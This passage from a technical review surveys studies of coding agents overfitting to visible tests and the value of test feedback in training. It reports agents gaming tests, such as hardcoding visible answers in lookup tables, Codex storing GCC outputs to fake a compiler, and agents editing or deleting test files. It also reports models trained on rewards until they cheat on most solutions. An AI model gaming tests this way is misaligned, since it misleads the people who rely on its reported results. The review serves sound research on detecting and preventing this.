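Khalifa and colleagues' formula suggests a narrower rule that penalises an attempt only if it passes the agent's tests and fails the clean ones. The two careful agents would keep their full reward, because their code passes the clean tests too. But the rule would also spare an agent that fixed the function and deleted an unrelated check. And it would penalise an agent that misread the issue, made `to_minutes` return −1 for "0m", and updated the old test in good faith to match.

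## Overfitting to tests the agent can read but not change

An agent can cheat on the visible tests without touching a test file. In the duration project, it could replace the whole function with a table of the five answers it can read in `test_duration.py`:

```
ANSWERS = {"45m": 45, "0m": 0, "2h": 120, "10h": 600, "1h30m": 90}

def to_minutes(text):
    return ANSWERS[text]
```

The restore step has nothing to undo here, so the function also passes the clean copy of the five tests.

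Different tests of the same behaviour do detect the table. Suppose the grader also runs five held-out tests, on "20m", "3h", "12h", "2h15m" and "10h5m". The table has no entry for any of these inputs, so the function crashes on all five. A function that actually converts durations passes, even though its author never saw the tests.

The visible-hidden gap, the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, puts a number on the difference.

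| Version of `to_minutes` | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up every number-letter pair | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Looks up the five visible answers | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100 |
| Reads only the first pair, with a special case for "1h30m" | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40 |
| Honest attempt that expects two digits for minutes after an hour | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20 |
| Looks up every duration up to 24 hours | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |

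The gap sorts the first three versions correctly. The fourth has a positive gap because an ordinary bug makes it fail on "10h5m". The fifth has no gap but fails on "30h".

Another way to look for overfitting is to read the agent's code. The review in *The Verification Horizon* that flagged overfitting to visible tests in 30% of rollouts looked for code that depends on sample inputs, expected strings, test fixture names or local file paths. In one flagged case, from the date library Carbon, the agent added a condition that checks whether a project uses its own conversion factors between units of time, as one visible test did. The review lists this only as a risk, because the condition may work correctly for everyone else. It takes further tests to find out whether code flagged this way is wrong.

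### Large programs and tests that combine features

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the gap on programs much larger than a single function. (They are a different team from the one that wrote *One to More, More to One*.) In each of the 30 tasks, the agent must write a whole program from a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and a set of visible tests. The reference implementations range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

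The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test may require all three in one query. The agent's specification states that people will use the program this way, and the reference implementation passes both sets. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out tests.

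The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent for an improved version and measured progress with the visible tests. Over about 2,000 runs, nearly all the agents ended close to a full score on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely.

The largest gaps were on the largest programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, the fit has an R² of 0.21, so size does not explain most of the variation. The slope also describes the worst runs rather than typical ones.

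Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out test scores, though even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that they scored almost the same on the visible tests but very differently on the held-out tests. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these and should do better on the same tasks if the trend holds.

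The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps. An earlier study by the same team, reprinted in an appendix, found a similar pattern in agents that tune code for graphics processors. The agents could measure the speed of their code in isolation, while the researchers also measured whether it sped up the training of a full model. The share of tasks in which the code ran faster in isolation but did not speed up training rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

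One run on the C compiler task shows how search can make overfitting worse. At one point Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. For another version, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version recognises a test program, looks up its output and produces code that prints it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search strategy kept the version with the higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler.

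An obvious remedy is to show the agent tests that combine features. Zhao and colleagues tried this with two levels of additional visible tests, the harder of which was comparable to the held-out set. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so its 26-point drop amounts to about three tests. The mixed results suggest that some agents lacked information about what to build, while others had that information but could not build the software.

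### Puzzles with a random split

*EvilGenie* (Gabor et al., 2025, revised May 2026) uses 154 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The agent can read and edit everything in its working folder, which contains the problem statement, a solution file, a file of test cases and a script that runs them. Before the agent starts, the researchers remove a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling it.

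Nine of the puzzles were ambiguous, meaning their tests contain errors or reject some correct answers. Outright cheating was rare on the other 145. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| On 145 unambiguous puzzles | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded test cases | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Modified the test files | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted a test file | 0 | 0 | 5 |
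| Submitted a heuristic | 1 | 30 | 0 |

Gemini's solutions were correct in these cases, and it deleted the test script only after they had passed, probably because it had learned to tidy up during training. Gabor and colleagues define a heuristic as a structured approach that works on many inputs without solving the problem, such as searching exhaustively when the input is small and answering 0 when it is large. They consider heuristics undesirable but don't count them as reward hacking, since a heuristic may be an agent's best effort.

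Hardcoding was much more common on the nine ambiguous puzzles, where Codex did it on four, Claude on three and Gemini on two. Some of these puzzles have several correct answers and the expected one is arbitrary, so an agent can hardly pass without copying it.

The study compares held-out tests with a language model that reads the problem and final code to judge whether the agent cheated. Across all the puzzles, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Human reviewers classified seven as reward hacking, three as heuristics and four as honest failures. Of the honest failures, three were too slow and one missed an edge case, and each failed only one held-out test.

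Five of the seven hacks came from the ambiguous puzzles. On the 145 fair puzzles, nine solutions showed this pattern, and only two of those were hacks.

The held-out tests also missed three of Claude's heuristics, which passed both sets because the puzzle's test cases did not cover enough of the possible inputs. Some of Claude's hardcoded solutions failed even the visible tests because they contained only a few of the answers, so a check that starts from solutions with a perfect visible score excludes them.

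GPT-5, acting as the judge, wrongly flagged one solution to the unambiguous puzzles and missed none of the known hacks. Gabor and colleagues conclude that the held-out tests added very little to the judge, though the tests take few resources to run and could serve as a first filter. The reviewers examined only 27 solutions, nearly all because an automatic method had flagged them, so the figures would not include a hack that every method missed. The conclusion probably doesn't extend to larger projects, because puzzle solutions are short and the model judges in *ImpossibleBench* missed much of the known cheating on repository tasks.

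### Why one study finds so much more than the other

In *EvilGenie*, 14 of 462 solutions (3%) passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. In *SpecBench*, Claude Code's visible score exceeded its held-out score by an average of 43 to 48 points under each of three search strategies. The models and the length of the programs explain part of the difference between these results. The search loop in *SpecBench* also contributes because it repeatedly selects for visible score, whereas an agent in *EvilGenie* works on one solution for ten minutes.

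But the main reason is probably that the researchers chose the held-out tests at random. This makes the two sets equally difficult, so an honest solution should do about equally well on both. For instance, if a puzzle has 23 visible and 10 held-out cases and a bug affects each case independently with a probability of 3.5%, the solution will pass all the visible cases and fail at least one held-out case about 13% of the time. That is the maximum, because both sets tend to miss rarer bugs and the visible tests tend to catch more common ones. Real test cases are not independent, but the calculation shows why honest mistakes rarely produce a gap between the two sets.

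*SpecBench*'s held-out tests are designed to be harder than its visible ones. A program can fail them just because combining features is harder than implementing each one, even if the agent didn't cheat. The held-out tests are therefore better for judging whether the program is usable, but worse for detecting cheating.

A random split has the opposite weakness. Both sets come from the same source, so they miss the same kinds of cases, which is how Claude's three heuristics passed. If nobody wrote a test for a duration over 24 hours, no split of the existing tests will expose the large lookup table.

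### Is a gap evidence of hacking?

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent has gamed the visible tests. They argue that the held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification, so a program that complies with it would pass both sets. This establishes that a program with a gap falls short of the specification, but not that the agent gamed the tests, since the task may have been too hard for it.

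The problem is worse because every model passes almost 100% of the visible tests, which makes the gap almost exactly the failure rate on the held-out tests. The two main trends are then that agents fail more of the hard held-out tests on large programs and that weaker models fail more of them than stronger models do, both of which would be true even if no agent ever cheated.

In the paper's case studies, too, deliberate exploits like the compiler table were rare. Much more often, the agent had built each feature separately, without the shared structure the features needed to work together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues write that this failure is not deliberate reward hacking, although it adds 65 points to a measure with that name.

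Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that had not been developed against *SpecBench*'s visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under human supervision, using a large public collection of test programs for GCC. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from 61 held-out tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The public collection contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues see this as proof that human-guided development can also lead to reward hacking, but a simpler description is that nobody had tested whether the compiler rejected invalid programs. Those 61 tests make up a fifth of the held-out set, so a compiler that handled every valid program correctly and accepted every invalid one would have a gap of 20 points.

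A small gap is also inconclusive. On the same task, some of the agents' programs had a gap of 0 because they did not work at all and failed both sets of tests, so the gap means little without the held-out score.

So the gap cannot be equated with hacking. It is still useful to anyone who relies on visible tests, because it measures how far those tests overstate the quality of the program. To isolate overfitting, researchers would need a comparison with agents that write the same program from the specification alone. Any gap for those agents must come from the difference in difficulty between the two test sets, and only the excess over it could come from optimising against visible tests. The supervised compiler is a rough substitute for those agents. Its gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for the agents that used one of the search strategies on that task. But it is also a far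 more elaborate program than they had time to write, so the difference of about 40 points is not all due to overfitting.

### Training on nothing but visible tests

Both benchmarks test models after training is finished. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on rewards from visible tests, mainly to develop a monitor that detects cheating from a model's internal activity.

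One of their experiments uses short Python problems from the MBPP collection. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, sees one test in the prompt, while the rest stay hidden, and answers once. It earns a reward of 1 if its code passes the visible test, minus a tiny penalty for long code. The researchers trained it ten times, changing only the random seed, and evaluated each run on 60 other problems after 120 training steps.

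| Runs without a monitor | Problems with the visible test passed | Problems with all tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 90–100% | 1.7% |
| Two | 0% | 0% |
| One | 8.3% | 0% |

In the seven runs, the model passed the visible test on nearly every problem but passed all the tests on only one problem out of 60. This gap is convincing evidence of hacking because the visible and hidden tests check the same small function. A model that passed the visible test that often without hacking would also get many of the functions right.

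The reward in this experiment gives the model an unusually strong incentive to hardcode answers. With one visible test, the model needs to hardcode only one answer. The length penalty adds to the incentive. When all eight attempts in a group pass, their rewards differ only in this penalty, so the update favours the shortest program, and a function that returns one fixed answer is usually shorter than a real solution.

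The tenth run again shows the weakness of judging by the gap alone. Jiang and colleagues label a run as hacking if the gap exceeds 30 points, and as "alive and honest" if the gap is smaller and the model passes at least 5% of the visible tests. The tenth run was labeled "alive and honest" even though the model didn't fully solve any problem. The researchers say explicitly that the label is not a claim about real honesty.

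With a penalty based on a monitor, the average share of fully solved problems rose from about 1% to 28%. Only two of ten runs still counted as hacking, one of them just over the threshold.

A second experiment is closer to ordinary agent work. Qwen3-8B had three turns to solve a competition problem. It could read the test file but not change it, and after each failed turn it was told the first case that failed. After training only to pass the visible tests, the model cheated in 82% to 91% of its passing solutions to new problems, as judged by GPT-5.4. Honest solutions that passed the visible tests made up only 5% to 8% of all attempts.

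The prompt invited this by saying that a program that recognises the example inputs and prints the expected outputs would count as a success. Before training, the model took a shortcut in 22% of attempts with this invitation and in 0.9% without it. The figures after training therefore measure how strongly a visible-test reward reinforces a shortcut the model already uses, but not how often a model would discover it under a neutral prompt.

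Removing the phrase "by any means necessary" had no such effect when the model could also edit the tests. It still took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts, and almost all of them were test edits. The comparison with 0.9% is rough, because the two groups of problems differ and the prompt still told the model that it could edit both files. But for this model, removing write access seems to have prevented many shortcuts, not just replaced them with hardcoded answers.

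In the same data, cheating and a gap between visible and hidden test results did not always occur together. Under strong penalties from the monitor, cheating fell to between 1% and 5% of passing solutions. Yet more than a third of the solutions that the judge considered honest, and that passed the visible tests, still failed at least one hidden test. The researchers' collection of attempts with read-only tests also includes 150 that took a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests.

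### Making the grading tests harder to fool

Held-out tests catch a shortcut only if they check something the shortcut gets wrong. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how often the grading tests of existing training tasks meet this condition. The study started with 17,861 repository tasks that had passed the usual check against the original code and the reference fix.

That check never tries a wrong fix, so they had an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B write some. The agent writes patches that a competent programmer might produce from the issue text but that do not solve the problem, then grades them with the program that computes the training reward. On 5,351 tasks (30%), at least one such patch earned full reward. Although the reward is measured directly, whether a patch is wrong remains the model's judgment.

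One task from the imaging library Pillow requires a function that inverts black-and-white images. The only fail-to-pass test calls the function without checking the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged scored 1. In a task from the hardware design library Amaranth, the agent had to rename a class, but a patch that only added the new name as an alias for the old one passed all 20 tests.

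The researchers then had the same model strengthen the tests of these 5,351 tasks. It could add tests or tighten existing ones, but every new check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. This rule is meant to prevent tests that reject correct solutions. Some repairs were small. One test used the line `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, which passes for any non-empty list because the second argument is an error message, not the expected length. The new version compares the list with the expected contents.

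The method worked as intended in an example from doccmd, a tool that runs commands on the code samples in documentation files. The issue was a request for doccmd to accept whole folders. The agent's shortcut ignored the user's settings and always searched for files ending in ".md" and ".rst", the extensions in the example. It passed the original tests but failed a test the agent then added, in which the user chooses a different extension and excludes ".rst".

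The procedure produced 4,909 strengthened test suites, each of which the reference fix passes and the original code fails. After making the suites for their training runs, Liu and colleagues added a requirement that a known shortcut must pass the old tests and fail the new ones, but they have applied it to only 20 tasks. In the other suites, the shortcut that exposed the weakness probably fails now, but this is unconfirmed.

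To see whether the stronger tests matter, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones.

| | Original tests | Strengthened tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks mastered by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | at most 55.5% through step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |

A task counts as mastered once all eight attempts in a group pass. The model trained with the stronger tests appeared to learn less on its training tasks but did better on new ones, as one would expect if the original tests had been rewarding wrong patches. The difference between the two models isn't a direct count of those patches, though, because each model learned from its own reward and they were submitting different code by step 250.

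The extra tests in the SWE-Gym experiment made no detectable difference, perhaps because they covered little more than a quarter of the tasks, whereas here every task had tests that a wrong patch could pass. Most comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* use one training run per condition, so some of the gain could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also did not examine which shortcuts the model trained on the original tests had learned.

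## What test feedback is worth to solving and to learning

Withholding the grading tests makes them harder to special-case, but it deprives honest agents of useful information. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests also lowered honest performance. Withholding tests can hurt training as well, because an agent without feedback may fail a hard task in all eight attempts of a group, and the reward then gives it nothing to learn from.

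The two losses need separate measurements, because feedback that helps an agent solve more tasks can leave training with fewer informative groups.

### One extra test during a repair

Tao and colleagues measured the first loss in *ExecCritic*, a September 2026 study that divides the work between two agents. A Test agent reads the issue and the original code, then writes a test for the requested behaviour. The harness accepts the test only if it runs properly on the original code and fails, since a test that already passes can't detect the bug. The Test agent can submit up to five times. The harness then freezes the accepted test, and a Repair agent, which may change only the source code, tries to make it pass.

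The Repair agent writes its first patch without the frozen test. The harness applies the patch and the test to a clean copy of the repository and returns part of the output, but never the test's source code. If the test passes, the harness submits the patch immediately. If it fails, the agent can revise the patch up to five times, with 40 turns per revision, or submit it anyway if the test looks wrong. The official hidden tests then determine whether the patch solves the task. If the Test agent produces no acceptable test, the first patch goes straight to grading, so every task counts towards the result.

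For comparison, the Repair agent also received oracle test feedback from the benchmark's real fail-to-pass tests. The table shows the share of tasks it solved, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the frozen test | GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frozen test | 81.5% | 61.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | not reported | not reported | 57.3% |
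| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.7% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Real fail-to-pass tests | 89.7% | 73.4% | 69.4% |

The agent can run the project's existing tests and write its own checks even in the first row, so the other rows measure the combined value of an additional, targeted test and extra turns for revision.

Test feedback helps a lot when the test is right. Oracle feedback recovered 8.2 of the 18.5 points that GPT-5.6 Sol was missing on SWE-bench Verified. The model's own generated tests achieved about half of this gain, but only 0.7 of 11.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test covers too little on Pro, because it focuses on a single behaviour and the median Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one on Verified. They add that the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

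Qwen did worse with its own tests than with none. Its tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix for only 22.2% of tasks, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol's tests. A wrong test can reject a correct first patch and lead the agent to break it. If the Test agent in the duration project required 130 for "1h30m", a correct `to_minutes` would return 90 and fail, and the Repair agent might change the function to match the test. Freezing the test prevents the Repair agent from correcting it as well as from weakening it.

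A task from Django shows how a good test helps. The agent had to make the program reject an argument of the wrong type, but its first patch skipped the check whenever the argument was empty. The generated test gave the program an empty list and checked for an error. After seeing the test fail, the agent changed the patch to skip the check only when the argument was missing, and the test passed.

### How much of the gain is leaked specification

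A real grading test can also reveal requirements that the task description leaves out. In pylint-4551, a single failed run would show the agent that the tests require a function called `get_annotation`. The agent could then pass without understanding the bug any better. Hiding the test's source does not prevent this, because a failure message usually prints the expected value. Part of any gain from oracle feedback therefore comes from leaked requirements.

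Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, compared oracle tests with other kinds of help. They took 1,243 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench Pro and extracted five kinds of information from each:

- *Reproduction tests* are the task's fail-to-pass tests. The agent received their names, their full source code and a command to run them.
- *Regression tests* are its pass-to-pass tests. The agent received a list of their names and a command.
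- *Edit location* gives the files, functions and lines that the reference fix changes.
- *Execution context* shows which functions call one another on the way to the bug, with the surrounding code but without the test's own code.
- *API usage* lists the function calls that the reference fix adds or changes, with their definitions.

The researchers added one of these at a time to the prompt of SWE-agent, a simple agent program, and told the agent to trust the addition fully. The agent had up to 120 steps to explore the repository, edit the code and run tests. The first row below shows the share of tasks solved without help, and the other rows show the gain from each addition in percentage points.

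| Information supplied | Bug fixes | New features | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 13.3% | 28.4% |
| Regression tests | +6.0 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| Edit location | +13.9 | +8.3 | +10.6 |
| API usage | +14.5 | +7.9 | +21.6 |
| Execution context | +16.6 | +9.3 | +12.5 |
| Reproduction tests | +44.1 | +46.2 | +42.0 |

With all five together, agents solved at least 97% of tasks in each of the four model-benchmark combinations tested.

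Regression tests helped least because they check only existing behaviour. They were also already in the repository, so the agent mainly learned which ones to run. The reproduction tests define the new behaviour precisely. Agents that had them read fewer files on average (4.4 instead of 8.0) and ran fewer test commands (4.7 instead of 11.5). Feedback alone may not explain the gain, since it might be expected to make agents run the tests more often.

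Li and colleagues also replaced the source code of the reproduction tests with a plain-language summary of the required features, without any assertions. The gain shrank by only 4%. They conclude that the tests helped mainly by clarifying the task. This fits the results of Deng and colleagues, whose written requirements and interfaces roughly tripled the pass rate without any change in test feedback. But the summary replaced only the test code, so the agents may still have been able to run the tests. If so, the experiment may not fully separate specification from feedback.

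Special-casing could also have produced part of the gain. The researchers inspected 50 patches themselves and had GPT-5 review the rest, and neither review found any cheating. GPT-5's review is weaker evidence because the model reviewers in *ImpossibleBench* missed a lot of known cheating.

Tests written by another agent also help, though less than the real ones. In a second experiment, on 100 tasks per data set, a stronger model extracted the information and a weaker model used it to solve the task. Reproduction tests raised the weaker model's success rate by 19 to 28 percentage points, and regression tests by 2 to 4. When the weaker model extracted the information itself, no kind of information added more than 4 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from the stronger model's understanding of the issue, which the test passed on to the weaker model.

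*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference for an agent system that works entirely from tests. The system solved 94.3% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it could run when it had the real tests, and 68.0% when it had to write its own. On tasks where all the tests it wrote were valid, it solved 93.3%. Han and colleagues infer that the main obstacle is now writing valid tests rather than solving them. However, the tasks for which a model can write valid tests are probably also easier to solve.

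One of their comparisons comes closer to measuring the effect of feedback alone. The system normally assigns each failing test to a separate agent, which steps through the code with a debugger and reports the cause of the failure. Without these agents, the success rate with real tests fell from 94.3% to 87.2%. Both conditions used the same specification, so the 7.1-point difference reflects better diagnosis, but also more computation.

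A reliable test also shows the agent when to stop. Suppose each patch has an independent 10% chance of being correct. If the agent can make five revisions and a test identifies a correct patch, its success rate rises from 10% to 47% (1 − 0.9^6), even if it learns nothing from the error messages.

### The value of ordinary checks

When a designer withholds the grading tests, the agent usually still has the project's existing tests and can write new ones. These tests give less information than an oracle test, and the benefit of writing more tests is surprisingly hard to detect.

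*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) changed the prompt to encourage or discourage new test files and compared the results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | New prompt | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
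| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in tasks solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 newly solved 27 tasks and no longer solved 27 others, so its total did not change. The results do not prove that the tests were useless, since the confidence interval for Kimi includes a loss of 6.4 points and all four models could still run existing tests and short checks on the command line. Chen and colleagues found that the test files mostly printed values for the agent to inspect and contained far fewer assertions that could fail.

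Better use of existing tests brings modest gains. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) replaced an agent's default regression tests with a small set relevant to the issue, which raised the share of issues solved by between 2.4% and 4.1%. Removing all execution feedback has a larger effect, at least on some tasks. In *Harness Engineering for Software Engineering via Modular Executable Dev-Primitives* (2026), removing it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's result from 97.0% to 93.8% on SWE-bench, but from 31.0 to 21.5 on a refactoring benchmark. A strong model may therefore seem to need little feedback on a benchmark it has nearly saturated.

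### Public tests for feedback, private tests for reward

Training can use different tests for feedback and reward. In an early example, *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained Meta's Llama models on competitive programming problems. A model has up to three attempts at each problem. After an attempt that fails a public test, it sees the input, the expected output and its program's output. Once it passes the public tests, or after the third attempt, the environment also runs private tests. The reward is 1 if the final program passes every test and −1 if it fails any, with a small penalty for responses that contain no valid code.

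Gehring and colleagues give two reasons for using separate tests for feedback and reward. If the same tests supplied both, a model could copy the expected outputs from the error messages into its next program. A small public set is also faster to run after every attempt.

The next table shows the share of test-set problems that the models solved with three independent programs and with up to three successive programs that build on feedback.

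| Model | Training | Independent programs | Successive programs with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Without feedback | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With feedback | 9.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Without feedback | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | With feedback | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, feedback barely helped either model. They often returned the same program even when the error message identified the fault. After the models were trained with feedback, it raised the smaller model's score by 6.5 points and the larger one's by 9.8. These are 2024 models, and current ones have had far more training in using test results, but the comparison shows that how much feedback helps depends on a skill that training can improve.

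To check whether the content of the feedback matters, the researchers gave the trained models error messages from an unrelated program, while still ending each attempt as soon as the real public tests passed. The models repaired their programs less reliably, so they had been using the messages and not just trying again. But when each model had ten full tries at a problem, the chance that at least one succeeded fell only slightly.

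Withholding feedback during training lowered the smaller model's result on the test set from 16.0% to 10.9%. In that version the model always had to write three programs, even if an earlier one had passed the public tests, which may explain part of the drop.

Gehring and colleagues also gave the trained models feedback from up to 20 tests, including private ones. On the validation set, the smaller model improved from 17.2% to 18.1% and the larger one from 37.5% to 40.4%. On the test set, the smaller model fell from 16.0% to 14.4%, while the larger one rose to 41.2% from a baseline reported as 38.0% in the appendix and 40.1% in the main results.

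One would expect a clearer benefit, since some of the tests used for feedback were also used for scoring. The models may have been unprepared for the longer messages. Most problems in the two evaluation sets have only one or two public tests, while the new feedback could list up to eight failures.

### How often a group of attempts has mixed results

With a pass/fail reward, a group-relative method needs at least one success and one failure in a group. Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K attempts succeed with probability p^K, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of mixed results is what remains:

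P(mixed) = 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

For groups of eight attempts, this gives:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that the group has mixed results |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% |
| 0.10 | 57% |
| 0.50 | 99% |
| 0.80 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 34% |

If feedback raises the success rate on a hard task from 0.02 to 0.10, the task produces a mixed group almost four times as often. If it raises the success rate on an easy task from 0.80 to 0.95, mixed groups become less than half as common. In general, feedback adds informative groups when it moves a task's success rate closer to one half and removes them when it moves the rate away.

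The overall effect therefore depends on the mix of tasks. The next table applies these success rates to two invented sets of 100 tasks, with one group of eight attempts per task.

| Training set | Feedback | Attempts that succeed | Expected mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hard tasks, 20 easy | No | 18% | 29 |
| 80 hard tasks, 20 easy | Yes | 27% | 52 |
| 40 hard tasks, 60 easy | No | 49% | 56 |
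| 40 hard tasks, 60 easy | Yes | 61% | 43 |

Feedback helps the agent solve more tasks in both sets, but it leaves fewer groups to learn from in the second. The average success rate alone doesn't reflect this drop.

In practice, the loss is often wasted computation. *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains that DAPO, a common method, discards groups with identical rewards after running them and draws new tasks until the batch is full. Filling a batch with 16 groups with mixed rewards would take about 860 attempts on average at a success rate of 0.02, but about 225 at 0.10.

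A mixed group can also produce a poor update. At a success rate of 0.02, 93% of mixed groups contain only one success, so the update depends heavily on what that one attempt did. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows formally why such updates are noisy. The formula also counts groups in which flawed tests gave the wrong rewards.

Training runs suggest that groups of attempts with no success are an obstacle to learning. In *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026), reinforcement learning alone improved results by only 3.7 to 5.2 points across four settings on SWE-bench Verified and a web research benchmark. Models that first trained on examples of successful attempts ended 1.5 to 8.5 points higher. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. The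 correlation doesn't establish causation, since a weaker model will fail every attempt on more problems anyway.

If feedback helps mainly on hard tasks, a trainer could supply it only on those tasks. Two hinting methods already work this way. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds hints only when every attempt in a group has failed, and *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) strengthens them only when successes are rare. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of attempts, guidance raises the chance of finding a success if and only if guided attempts succeed more often than unguided ones.

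However, hints based on test results can leak the tests. *SPROUT* (2026), which trains software agents, found that agents often recited such hints or quoted test names and expected values from them, so their later steps relied on information they would not have in normal use. *SPROUT* instead adds the guidance as a step in the agent's own words, which must not mention hidden tests, and uses a judge to filter out violations.

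### What training with test feedback achieved

Tao and colleagues trained the Repair agent in *ExecCritic* on tasks that the untrained Qwen model solved less than 40% of the time at the first attempt, because tasks it often solves leave little to revise. For each task, they chose one real fail-to-pass test. The agent received the test's output as feedback throughout the attempt but never saw its source. Each of the 100 training steps used 16 groups of eight attempts, with rewards that differed within each group.

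| Result of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid patch, or a forbidden change to the tests | 0 |
| The patch fails the chosen test | 0.1 |
| The patch passes the chosen test but not all the official tests | 0.2 |
| The patch passes everything after a revision | 1.0 |
| The first patch passes everything | 1.5 |

Because this reward has several levels, the formula for mixed groups no longer gives the share of groups with a learning signal. If all eight attempts fail, those that pass the chosen test still score higher than the rest. If all eight succeed, the agent can still learn to prefer solving the task on the first try. The bonus preserves some of the signal that feedback would otherwise remove on easier tasks.

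The researchers then compared several ways of training the Repair agent. At evaluation, every version made its revisions using tests from a trained Test agent rather than the real ones. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified that each version solved.

| Training of the Repair agent | First patch | After revisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 64.1% |
| Without test feedback | 68.7% | 70.3% |
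| With real-test feedback, no first-patch bonus | 66.4% | 71.4% |
| With real-test feedback and the bonus | 68.3% | 72.6% |
| With generated-test feedback | 67.6% | 70.9% |

Training with test feedback did not improve the first patch compared with training without it. The 2.3-point benefit appeared only after the agent revised its patch with feedback. Without the bonus, the first patch got worse, perhaps because the agent learned to rely on later corrections. Similarly, in *RLEF*, training with feedback greatly improved the smaller Llama model's results with feedback but not without it, although the larger model improved in both settings.

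Training the Test agent mattered at least as much. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples from a stronger model raised the share of its tests that failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix from 22.2% to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. Without the fine-tuning, the reward stayed low and unstable during reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to the untrained model's many invalid or uniformly unsuccessful submissions, which differed too little within groups to provide much to learn from. With the trained Repair agent, using tests from the trained Test agent instead of the untrained model raised the final result from 64.6% to 72.6%.

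The complete system scored 72.6%, 11.4 points higher than the untrained agent without a frozen test, which scored 61.2%. Tao and colleagues state that this comparison was not compute-matched, because the system also uses computation to write tests and revise patches. Revisions took an average of 13 extra turns in the 120 attempts that needed them, not counting the computation used to write the tests. An agent without a frozen test might achieve some of the same gain if it could use that computation to search longer or produce several patches. The comparison between training with and without feedback has a similar limitation, since attempts with revisions can run for up to 200 additional turns.

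## How withheld tests change the work being practised

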